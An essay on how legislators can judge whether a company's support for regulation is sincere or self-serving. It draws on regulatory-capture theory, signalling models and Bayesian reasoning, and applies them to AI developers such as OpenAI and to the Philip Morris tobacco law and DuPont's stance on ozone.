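# Costly signals of sincere corporate support for regulation

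## Why a company's word is weak evidence that it wants to be regulated

When a company asks to be regulated, outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the request. In a well-known case, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that government intervention in artificial intelligence would be "critical", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. When a senator asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent expert audits.

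Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records the senators' surprise. Dick Durbin could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman replied that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's benefits and dangers, and that the dangers were why an agency was necessary.

That may well have been the reason. But a chief executive with quite different reasons for wanting an agency would have given the same answer. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The hearing therefore raises the question of what OpenAI could have done that a firm seeking only its own advantage would not.

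### Why a firm might want a rule

Economists have long suspected that companies profit from their own regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler proposed that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. He argued that an industry with political influence might ask for rules rather than money because a subsidy would attract newcomers to share it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects existing firms' gains. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American airline routes, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Occupational licences also keep newcomers out, since working without one is a crime.

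Stigler also tested for the pattern with data. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. If railway interests influenced the limits, they should have been tighter in states where the average rail journey was short, because trucks competed most with trains there. Stigler found this pattern across 48 states, even after he allowed for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Texas and Louisiana explicitly set a lower limit for trucks that competed with trains. A truck could carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

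This falls short of proving the general claim. When Stigler tried a similar exercise on the dates when states began licensing eleven occupations, he conceded that the results were not robust. He also accepted that some measures, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they target. An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Economists now associate the article with regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it governs, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase there. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that should constrain them.

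An industry that wants protection seldom says so openly, and it usually has allies with more respectable motives. Bruce Yandle described this alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and occasionally feared that he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of them. His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for one day a week. Legislators who support the law can give the Baptists' reason in public.

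In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out how large an advantage a firm must gain before it should welcome a burden on itself. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a big firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can avoid that loss. Its rivals cut their output, so it can raise its price or take market share immediately, even if nobody goes out of business. They noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

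Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small competitors that follow it. Suppose a rule adds ΔAC to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and ΔMC to the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The fringe produces less, so the market price rises, and the dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. That happens when

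ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the fringe expands when the price rises. For a firm with half the market and both responses equal to 1, the right-hand side is one third, so the firm profits from any rule that adds less than a third as much to its own unit cost as to its rivals'. If buyers hardly react to price, with ε at 0.25, the right-hand side rises to two thirds.

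A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so "the rule would cost us too" is a weak reason to trust it. Salop and Scheffman found that where outsiders cannot easily enter a market, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits, provided that marginal costs rise by more than average costs and buyers have few alternatives.

### How Altman's request looks in this light

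OpenAI is one of only a handful of frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. The licence Altman described would give the government blocking power, the legal authority to stop a model's release or use. Much of the expense of complying (lawyers, security staff, audits) would presumably be fixed, and a large company can spread fixed costs over many more customers than a small one can.

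Altman seemed aware of the problem. He told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against burdens that his company could bear but a smaller one could not. This is the best evidence from the hearing that he was sincere, because a firm trying to impose costs on small competitors has no obvious reason to ask that they be exempt. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, agreed and named regulatory capture as another danger.

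But the exemption protects small firms only while they stay small. A start-up would need the licence once its models caught up with OpenAI's, which is when it would become a serious rival. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold fixed today will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Altman did say that a threshold set by computing power would have to change over time.

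Altman's request would also have cost OpenAI nothing for a while. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said he did not want one for what models could do then, only for the far more powerful systems that might come later. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is a little softer, referring to "licensing or registration requirements". He was vague about legal liability, which had more immediate costs. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue, Altman first said this was beyond his legal expertise, then agreed that companies should have clear responsibility. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* took the sceptical view that a company expecting regulation anyway may as well look welcoming and help to shape it.

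None of this shows that Altman was insincere. It shows that his testimony fits both accounts of him about equally well.

### Sincere and self-serving support

A firm's support for a rule is sincere if the firm would still back the rule even if it left the firm worse off, counting every private benefit. The support is self-serving if the firm gives it only because the rule, or being seen to back it, leaves the firm better off. Private benefits include sales, goodwill with regulators, easier recruitment, a calmer public and avoiding a harsher law.

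Yandle's example shows how the definition works. Baptists and bootleggers back the same ban on Sunday liquor sales, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their support for it. If the bill also paid for police to hunt down illegal sellers, the Baptists would still support it but the bootleggers would not.

Self-serving support need not involve any lying. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the same Senate hearing that her company wanted rules because trust is its licence to operate. That is a commercial reason, openly given, and she may have believed every word. It leaves open whether IBM would go on asking for rules that cost more than the trust was worth. (IBM's enthusiasm did have a limit that day: she told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary.)

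Most firms have mixed motives. The people who run an AI company may believe the technology is dangerous and also have investors to satisfy, so the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Altman told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, and he added in his written testimony that a nonprofit controlled the company and that binding commitments capped its investors' profits. Those facts, as they stood in 2023, make it less likely that he wanted a licensing system to get rich from it. They do less to dispel suspicion of the company, which needed very large sums of capital to build its models, according to the same testimony, and would have found that capital easier to raise with fewer competitors.

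The sincerity of a firm's support is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask how much worse off a rule could leave the firm before it withdrew that support. One developer might accept a month's delay to every product, while another might change sides over a single lost contract. Both have mixed motives, but a legislator should rely on the first much more than the second.

It is also a mistake to reject a rule because a company backs it out of self-interest. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Such rules may do good on balance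 and still favour the biggest companies. A firm can also sincerely support a rule that turns out to be useless, so the rule has to be judged on its merits whether or not the firm is sincere.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

Nobody can look up what a firm would do under a hypothetical rule that hurt it. Political scientists have run into this problem when studying the history of the American welfare state, where business groups often endorsed a reform shortly before it passed. Peter Swenson, the best-known of those who take such support seriously, argues that large firms already paying for pensions and benefits wanted the state to take over these costs so that they could compete better with smaller firms that had never paid them.

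Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, reply that a position taken in politics often reveals only what a group thinks it can get. If Congress has narrowed the choice to a moderate bill and a sweeping one, a company that would prefer no reform backs the moderate bill, and historians later find it on record as a supporter of reform. Hacker and Pierson call such support induced or strategic. To establish what a business wanted, they look for its preferences *ex ante*, before events narrowed the options, and ask who or what narrowed them. Before the Great Depression, in their account, American states were so afraid of driving employers away that employers hardly needed to lobby. The Depression moved the decisions to Washington, where the threat of leaving mattered less, and after the Social Security Act passed, employers had strong reasons to adapt to it. Their acceptance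 of the Act is therefore weak evidence of what they had wanted ten years earlier.

It is easy to make the same error with AI. A frontier developer that faces strict laws in several states might endorse a mild federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. The company could truthfully say that it had asked for federal regulation, even though the law would leave it with fewer rules to follow.

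*The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman, 2012) takes its title phrase and starting point from Hacker and Pierson. It examines apparent business support for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans that became law in 1965. Republicans close to business voted for the bill in large numbers, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support the proposal that became one of its main parts. Broockman concluded that none of them truly wanted the programme, and that they promoted narrower alternatives to limit it as its passage became likely. He sees something similar in 2010, when many drug companies supported the Affordable Care Act in return for concessions, though they appear to have preferred no act.

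Broockman is more hopeful than his predecessors about solving the problem. He compares what the same group says at different times and to different audiences. If support appears only once a bill is likely to pass, or only in front of people who can grant favours, it is probably strategic. A position that a group held when the bill had no chance, and repeated in private to its own members, is much better evidence of sincerity.

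Swenson held to his position in *Misrepresented Interests* (2018), where he returned to Medicare and argued that scholars just as readily make the opposite mistake of treating the official opposition of national business organisations as the opinion of businesses. Chapin (2019), who welcomed the article, stresses Swenson's finding that trade associations often fought reform without strong support from their members. An AI developer may likewise belong to an association that lobbies against a bill the developer says it likes. Swenson would give weight to what firms said in private letters and meetings, separately from their associations' positions.

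The historians in this dispute are asking whether a business preferred a reform to no reform, which is a different question from the one about AI developers. A business can prefer a reform for entirely self-serving reasons. If Swenson is right, the large firms he describes wanted the reform because it helped them against smaller competitors. Sincere support, as defined above, is harder to establish, because the firm must be willing to lose by the reform.

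The two sides do agree that an official public position proves very little, and both would rather see private papers. Broockman had President Johnson's recorded telephone calls, the minutes of closed committee sessions and the files of the business lobbies, many of which researchers could not see until more than forty years after the vote. An aide whose senator votes next month has no such archive, but can still make a rough version of Broockman's comparison from public statements and lobbying records. The aide can also look for acts that a firm would have found too expensive if it only wanted credit for supporting regulation.

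## When a cost is evidence of sincerity

Employers judging job applicants have much the same difficulty as legislators judging companies. Every applicant claims to be a good worker, and the employer learns the truth only some time after hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an applicant's education can show whether the claim is true, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful. The model became a foundation of the theory of costly signals, though its conditions are stricter than the term "costly signals" suggests.

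### Spence's job market

In Spence's model, less productive workers are each worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are each worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, but it is easier for the more productive workers. The cost of y units of education, in money, time and effort, is y/2 for them and y for the others. The employer picks a level of education, y*, and assumes that everybody who has reached it is worth 2 and everybody else is worth 1.

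Nobody then has a reason to stop short of y* or to go beyond it, so each worker gets either y* units or none. A less productive worker earns 1 without education and clears 2 − y* with it, and so does without if y* is greater than 1. A more productive worker clears 2 − y*/2 with education, which is better than 1 if y* is less than 2. The two groups therefore behave differently whenever

1 < y* < 2

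With y* at 1.5, for instance, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 0.5, and a more productive one ends up with 1.25. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's assumption turns out to be right. Economists say such a signal separates the two types.

A lower education requirement can fail to separate the two groups. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group and that y* is only 0.4. The employer now pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with that much education, and 1 to anyone without it. A less productive worker who studies keeps 1.1 after the cost of studying, which is more than 1, so everybody studies. Because both types send the signal, which is called pooling, the employer can't tell them apart, even though every worker has borne the cost. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entrance requirement that conveys no information.

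Signaling also requires an available act of the right size. Spence points out that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, three would cost even the productive workers too much, and one would not distinguish them from less productive workers. Legislators may face a similar gap when a company can only issue a press release or abandon its main product.

### The same test for a company and a bill

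In Spence's model, workers differ in ability. Companies that support a rule differ in what they want from it, but the condition for telling them apart has the same form. The act must cost a self-serving firm more than the firm gains from it, but cost a sincere firm less than it gains.

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to back a bill in public. It does so if

d(V + G − C) + R − S > 0

Here d is how much the company's support raises the chance that the bill passes. V is the value the company puts on the public benefit, which is zero for a self-serving company. G is what it gains from the burdens on its rivals, the effect that Salop and Scheffman analysed, and C is what the rule costs the company. R is the gain in reputation, sales and recruits from taking the position, and S is the money spent and allies lost by doing so. R and S are outside the brackets because they don't depend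 on whether the bill passes.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, a company's support raises a bill's chance of passage by ten percentage points (d = 0.1). The rule would cost the company 500 and bring it 100 at its rivals' expense. Supporting the bill earns it 30 in reputation and costs it 20. A self-serving firm places no value on the public benefit, so its expected payoff from support is 0.1 × (0 + 100 − 500) + 30 − 20 = −30, and it keeps quiet. A sincere firm that values the public benefit at 600 has an expected payoff of 0.1 × (600 + 100 − 500) + 30 − 20 = 30, so it endorses the bill, and the endorsement distinguishes it from the self-serving firm.

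It takes only one change to spoil this:

| Change to the example | Self-serving firm | Sincere firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | +30 | Separates |
| Rivals suffer more (G = 500) | +10 | +70 | Pools |
| The public is more impressed (R = 70) | +10 | +70 | Pools |
| A state law would impose 400 of the cost anyway (C = 100) | +10 | +70 | Pools |
| The bill is doomed (d = 0) | +10 | +10 | Pools |

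The state-law row describes the situation Hacker and Pierson warned about. Because of this case, C has to be the cost of the rule compared with what would happen without it.

The reputation row shows a problem with rewarding good behaviour. In the example, a self-serving firm breaks even when R reaches 60 and endorses the regulation above that, so the more warmly journalists and legislators receive an endorsement, the less they can learn from it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists this among the hazards of judging AI developers by their signals. Once companies know which act earns them trust, they have a reason to perform it whatever their intentions, and the act is no longer good evidence of those intentions.

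R is likely to be large for AI developers. Spence limited his model to people who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation, and he warned that markets with regular sellers would work differently. A big AI company meets the same legislators every year. That gives it a reason to be truthful, but it also gives a self-serving company a reason to accept a loss now to be believed later.

The doomed bill differs from the other rows because a larger sacrifice would not make support for it a signal of sincerity. When G is 500, a sincere firm could still prove itself by spending more, since an act that costs the company more than 30 but less than 90 would separate the two firms. This range corresponds to Spence's range between 1 and 2. For the doomed bill, d is zero, so both firms' payoffs are R − S, and any sacrifice large enough to deter one firm also deters the other. Subtracting one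 firm's payoff from the other's leaves only d × V, so public support is informative about sincerity only if it might change the outcome.

An endorsement can be evidence of sincerity even if it has only a small effect on the outcome. With the original figures, a self-serving firm would stay silent if it thought its support raised the chance of passage by more than 2.5 percentage points. But that increase, d, falls towards zero when a bill has no chance or is certain to pass, so an endorsement is stronger evidence when the result is in doubt and the company's support might change it. The relevant estimate is the company's own at the time, so a firm that endorsed a bill it expected to fail deserves little credit if the bill unexpectedly became law.

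This is consistent with Broockman's trust in positions that groups held while a bill had no chance of passing, because the groups in his strongest cases expressed the same positions in private, where they could gain no public credit. But a company that publicly endorses such a bill gets all of R at no risk.

An endorsement that separates sincere companies from insincere ones can still come from a company with mixed motives. With the original figures, any company that values the public benefit at more than 300 would endorse the regulation. The endorsement therefore shows that V is above 300, and if sincerity is a matter of degree, a single act can show little more than such a minimum.

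### Why the size of the sacrifice can mislead

Biologists have argued for decades about a similar question. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that conspicuous displays such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are costly. On this view, a tail that reduces the male's chance of survival is a test that a weak male would fail. He called this the Handicap Principle and extended it to all animal signals, and it spread into the social sciences. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it was wrong from the start.

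Penn and Számadó report that later theoretical work has shown that the costs honest signallers incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends instead on differences between signallers. In a model that Alan Grafen published in 1990, displays are honest because each extra bit of display costs a poor-quality male more than it costs a good one. Grafen thought this vindicated Zahavi. Penn and Számadó disagree, because Zahavi thought that waste kept signals honest, whereas selection in Grafen's model favours males who signal efficiently and keep their costs down. They add that honesty can also evolve when the two types face the same costs but benefit differently. The title of a later paper they wrote with others states the conclusion: *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

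Penn and Számadó count Spence's model among the forerunners of the Handicap Principle, but their objection to that principle hardly applies to his model. Spence stated that education cannot distinguish workers unless it costs the productive ones less, and his example in which everyone studies shows that a costly signal can convey nothing. The objection does count against the common habit of treating any large corporate sacrifice as proof of good faith.

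Companies are like animals for which a signal has the same cost but different benefits. In the example above, C and S are the same for both firms, but the sincere firm values something in the bill that the self-serving firm does not care about. The amount a company has spent supporting a rule therefore matters less than whether the spending would also have made sense for a company that placed no value on the rule's public benefit. Twenty million dollars spent on a bill that would cripple a competitor may be an ordinary investment, while a much smaller sum spent on a bill that hurts only the donor is hard to explain that way.

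### Four ways of paying

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts the costs of signals by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Political scientists who study threats between states already used two of the four resulting mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands, which James Fearon set out in 1997. Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs.

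A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. For example, a company that pays for advertisements in favour of a bill does not get the money back if it later changes its mind.

A tied-hands signal is a commitment that costs the sender nothing unless it breaks its word. For example, an AI developer might promise to release no model without an outside test, and write into its contracts that customers get a refund if it breaks the promise. A company that means to keep the promise expects to pay nothing, so a signal can be credible without costing an honest company anything. The signal is weaker if the company can change the commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, a critical commentary on a revision of the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, describes the company's earlier commitments as softly binding. Anthropic had treated them as costly to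 break, but it had reserved the right to change them, and it did.

Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, as when a company commits to funding an independent testing body for ten years. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Some instalments are unavoidable because dismantling what was built would cost more than keeping it. Others depend on the sender continuing to pay, so the sender may also need to tie its hands, for example with a contract that makes the funding hard to withdraw.

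The sender incurs a reducible cost up front but gets value back by following through. Quek compares it to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. A company could, for example, build the safety laboratory a bill would require while Congress is still considering the bill. If the bill passes, the company would have needed the laboratory anyway.

Quek tested how people react to each mechanism in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They learned what the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw one mechanism at a cost of 0, 2 or 10.

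| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with the cost recovered if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

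High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more believable than it was with no cost attached. Instalment costs made little difference. The gap between 4.00 and 4.35 could easily be chance, which suggests that people discount future costs. For these three mechanisms, a low cost was no better than none. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. Only reducible costs helped at both the low and high levels. Quek suspects that people find it natural for someone to follow through to get their money back.

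Only comparisons within a row are safe. A threat with a cost of zero is the same threat in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions evidently shifted ratings by more than a point, as much as most of the costs did. The experiments also measured what people believed, which may differ from what they ought to believe. In earlier games that Quek ran, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did contain information, but their opponents gave way no more often when they saw it.

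The larger difficulty in applying Quek's scheme to companies is that it concerns whether a sender will carry out a threat or promise, and a company may do so for entirely selfish reasons. Reducible costs show the problem best. Suppose that the self-serving firm in the earlier example already runs a safety laboratory because its customers demanded one, and so has already paid 400 of the 500 that the bill would cost. Its remaining cost is 100, its gain from rivals' burdens is still 100, and its payoff from endorsing the bill rises from −30 to +10. Its support is now fully credible but still entirely self-serving, like that of the pension-paying firms in Swenson's history. The expense would be much better evidence of sincerity if the company had built the laboratory without customer demand and before it could know whether the bill would pass.

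### Costly signals come to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were mainly concerned with how governments and companies could reveal their intentions and avoid dangerous misunderstandings. Their examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models. Their examples of sunk costs include large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms. They list continuing verification of AI systems and methods of accounting for the chips in data centres as instalment costs. They class investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, as a reducible cost.

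The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. This definition suits a government that wants others to believe its promises, but it is too loose for judging a company's motives, because a self-serving company might expect never to back down. For example, a developer that would profit from a licensing law can stake its reputation on supporting one. The report's examples need the same caution, since obeying a compulsory licence is no evidence of what a company wants, although campaigning for the licence might be.

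*Decoding Intentions* includes case studies of military AI, the American government's promotion of democratic values in AI, and the release of large language models, where it contrasts Anthropic's handling of Claude with OpenAI's of GPT-4. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A firm might hold back a product because it is not ready, and outsiders might mistake the delay for a sacrifice. Anyone estimating S therefore has to consider how costly the company thought the act was.

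### What an honest company pays

In theory, a sincere company could send a signal that costs it nothing but would ruin an insincere company. Research on relations between states suggests that such signals are scarce when the message is friendly. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares states that want to show they will fight with states that want to show they are harmless. A leader who intends to fight can publicly vow to do so, and is harmed only by backing down. A peaceful state has fewer such options. Disarming makes even a sincere state more vulnerable to third parties. Yoder reviews the main signals scholars have proposed for reassurance, including arms control, trade and support for international institutions, and finds that under broad conditions they are costly for sincere states too.

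An AI developer that asks for regulation is trying to reassure outsiders. If it accepts a burden before its competitors do, it loses sales to them whether or not it is sincere. According to Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the information that would convince outsiders may also compromise trade secrets, users' privacy or security measures, and decisive proof may require a company to give up flexibility it is unwilling to lose.

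Yoder infers that honest states often send only weak signals, which dishonest states can copy. Honest states may also leave the burden to others. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world economy, and the British found it hard to tell whether the Americans disliked that order or were simply benefiting from it without contributing. A sincere AI company may likewise stay silent about a bill because a competitor is already paying to promote it, so silence is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems.

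Legislators can affect what a company loses or gains by endorsing a regulation. Yoder mentions a strategy in which a state maintains limited opposition to a rising power however well that power behaves, so that a hostile power gains less by pretending to be friendly. A legislator could similarly give companies no favours in return for endorsements. If R falls from 30 to zero in the original example, the self-serving firm's payoff drops to −60, which makes imitating the sincere firm much less attractive. But the sincere firm's payoff also drops, to zero, so it may not endorse the regulation either. Withholding favours therefore makes endorsements more reliable as signals of sincerity, but legislators receive fewer of them.

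Cooperation now may also reveal little about later intentions. Yoder notes that states gaining power have good reason to cooperate while they are weak, whatever they intend to do later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find this problem especially severe with AI. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and by then the country's leaders or their aims may have changed. Both points apply to companies on a smaller scale. A developer that can afford a $500 million cost this year may have much more to lose from regulation in three years, and its chief executive by then may not be the one who made the promise.

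### How far one act should move an observer

So far, all firms of the same type have behaved alike, but real companies face different costs, misjudge a bill's chances and disagree internally. Some sincere firms will therefore fail to send a signal, and some self-serving ones will send it. An observer needs to know how much more likely sincere firms are to send it. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* gives five reasons to listen to someone who is openly trying to change one's mind. One is costly signalling, in which some messages are easier to send for people whose claims are true.

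Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that before a company acts, an aide thinks the odds that its support is sincere are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The aide also judges that 60% of sincere firms in its position would take a certain costly step, and 15% of self-serving ones. The ratio of these percentages, the likelihood ratio, is 4. When the company takes the step, the aide multiplies the odds by 4:

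1/3 × 60/15 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of about 57%. If 100 of 400 companies are sincere, and 60 of those take the step along with 45 of the other 300, then 60 of the 105 companies that take it are sincere.

Sincere firms are four times as likely as self-serving ones to take this step, but the aide ends up only slightly more than 50% confident that the company is sincere, because self-serving firms are much more common. A second aide who started from even odds would be 80% confident, even though both agree on how strongly the step favors sincerity.

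Not taking the step is also evidence. Of the same 400 companies, 40 sincere and 255 self-serving ones do not take it, so a company that holds back has about a 14% chance of being sincere. That is 11 percentage points below the starting figure, a smaller change than the 32-point rise for a company that acts.

The result depends heavily on the 15%. That number is also the hardest to estimate, because the aide has to work out what a company with no interest in the public benefit would have done. If only 5% of self-serving firms would take the step, the probability of sincerity rises to 80%. If 30% would, it falls to 40%. If the rule hurts rivals so badly that 60% of self-serving firms would back it too, the probability stays at 25%, however much the company spent.

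## First test: who gains from the rule

An observer can estimate how likely a self-serving firm would have been to endorse a rule by working out what the rule would do to the firm and its rivals. This takes five steps, which rely mostly on public information:

1. Get the text that the firm backs. A company that supports "sensible regulation" can disown any particular bill, so the observer needs a bill or a draft, along with any amendments the company asked for.
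2. List which companies the text covers, which it exempts and when each duty starts. Exemptions for products already on sale deserve special attention.
3. Estimate the burden on the firm and on each main rival, relative to their sales. Leave out anything a company already does voluntarily.
4. Work out what would happen without the rule. The alternative may be a harsher law, a collection of different state laws or a wave of lawsuits.
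5. Estimate whether the rule could pass, and whether the firm's support would make any difference.

The observer then asks whether a company in the same position that didn't care about the public benefit would back the rule. If it would, the endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity, though it isn't evidence of bad faith either. If it would fight the rule, the endorsement is strong evidence of sincerity. The steps cover most of the payoff formula for endorsing a bill, but they leave out the firm's reputational gain, which is harder to see from outside.

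Four older cases, whose outcomes are known, show how well this works.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco in August 1996, Philip Morris and four other cigarette makers sued to stop it. They won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. By then Philip Morris had changed its position, and it spent much of the next decade asking Congress to give the FDA the authority that the Court had denied. Congress did so in June 2009.

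The law favored cigarettes that were already on the market. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks 2009) explains that products on sale by February 15, 2007 did not need the FDA's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* says that new products needed approval unless the agency found them "substantially equivalent" to an existing product or a minor modification of one. The FDA could restrict advertising, but it could not ban cigarettes or require makers to remove all the nicotine. Landman, a researcher on tobacco documents, noted that Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, had 51% of the market, and that *Fortune* magazine had called the bill the "Altria Earnings Protection Act". *Compromise or Capitulation?* argues that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo.

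Philip Morris's rivals also thought it would gain from the bill. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds told CSP Daily News, in *Drawing Old Battle Lines*, that the bill would give Philip Morris an unfair advantage because advertising limits would make it hard for Reynolds to reach smokers. Lorillard, a smaller company, complained that the bill would favor its larger rivals.

It is less obvious that Philip Morris would gain overall. In *Thank You for Regulating*, published a few months before the law passed, Barker pointed out that less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market. If total sales fell by 10%, a company with 51% of the market would need nearly 57% of what remained to sell as many cigarettes as before. Barker concluded that Philip Morris must still have expected a net gain, but called the split in the industry a mystery.

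Much of the answer was in the company's own files, which became public under the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states. McDaniel and Malone searched them in the summer of 2004 for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and identified about 3,000 relevant documents. They found that Philip Morris saw some regulation as inevitable and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one. The company also had a condition that its public white paper did not mention, which was to keep an existing law that protected cigarette makers from certain lawsuits in state courts. When Senate staff drafted a bill that would have removed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

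The documents also show a benefit to the company's reputation, separate from any advantage over rivals. In a poll that Philip Morris commissioned in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. McDaniel and Malone concluded that repairing its image was the company's main motive. Philip Morris also ran 12 focus groups to test how to explain its change of position. Participants found commercial reasons more believable than moral ones, so a company's candour about its self-interest may itself be good marketing. One of the company's lawyers also told a member of Congress that opposition from other cigarette makers would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

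The best argument for Philip Morris's sincerity is that it kept supporting regulation as the terms got tougher. In 2001 it wanted text-only health warnings covering a quarter of the pack. The 2009 law required large graphic ones, and Altria's chief executive endorsed it, with reservations about limits on the company's speech. That shows the company was willing to accept stricter terms than it had wanted in order to get a law, but a self-serving firm might have done the same for a protected market and a better reputation.

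The bill, the market shares and the rivals' complaints were all public before the 2009 vote, and McDaniel and Malone had published their study in 2005. An observer who followed the five steps would have expected a purely self-serving company in Philip Morris's position to back the bill, and so would have learned almost nothing about the company's sincerity from its support.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

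In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile resisted restrictions for years. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. It then supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that required a 50% cut in production, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

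*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains how the limits suited DuPont. CFCs had become a poor business, with prices that had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the substitutes had no market until governments limited CFCs. A shrinking supply would also support the price of the remaining CFCs. A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

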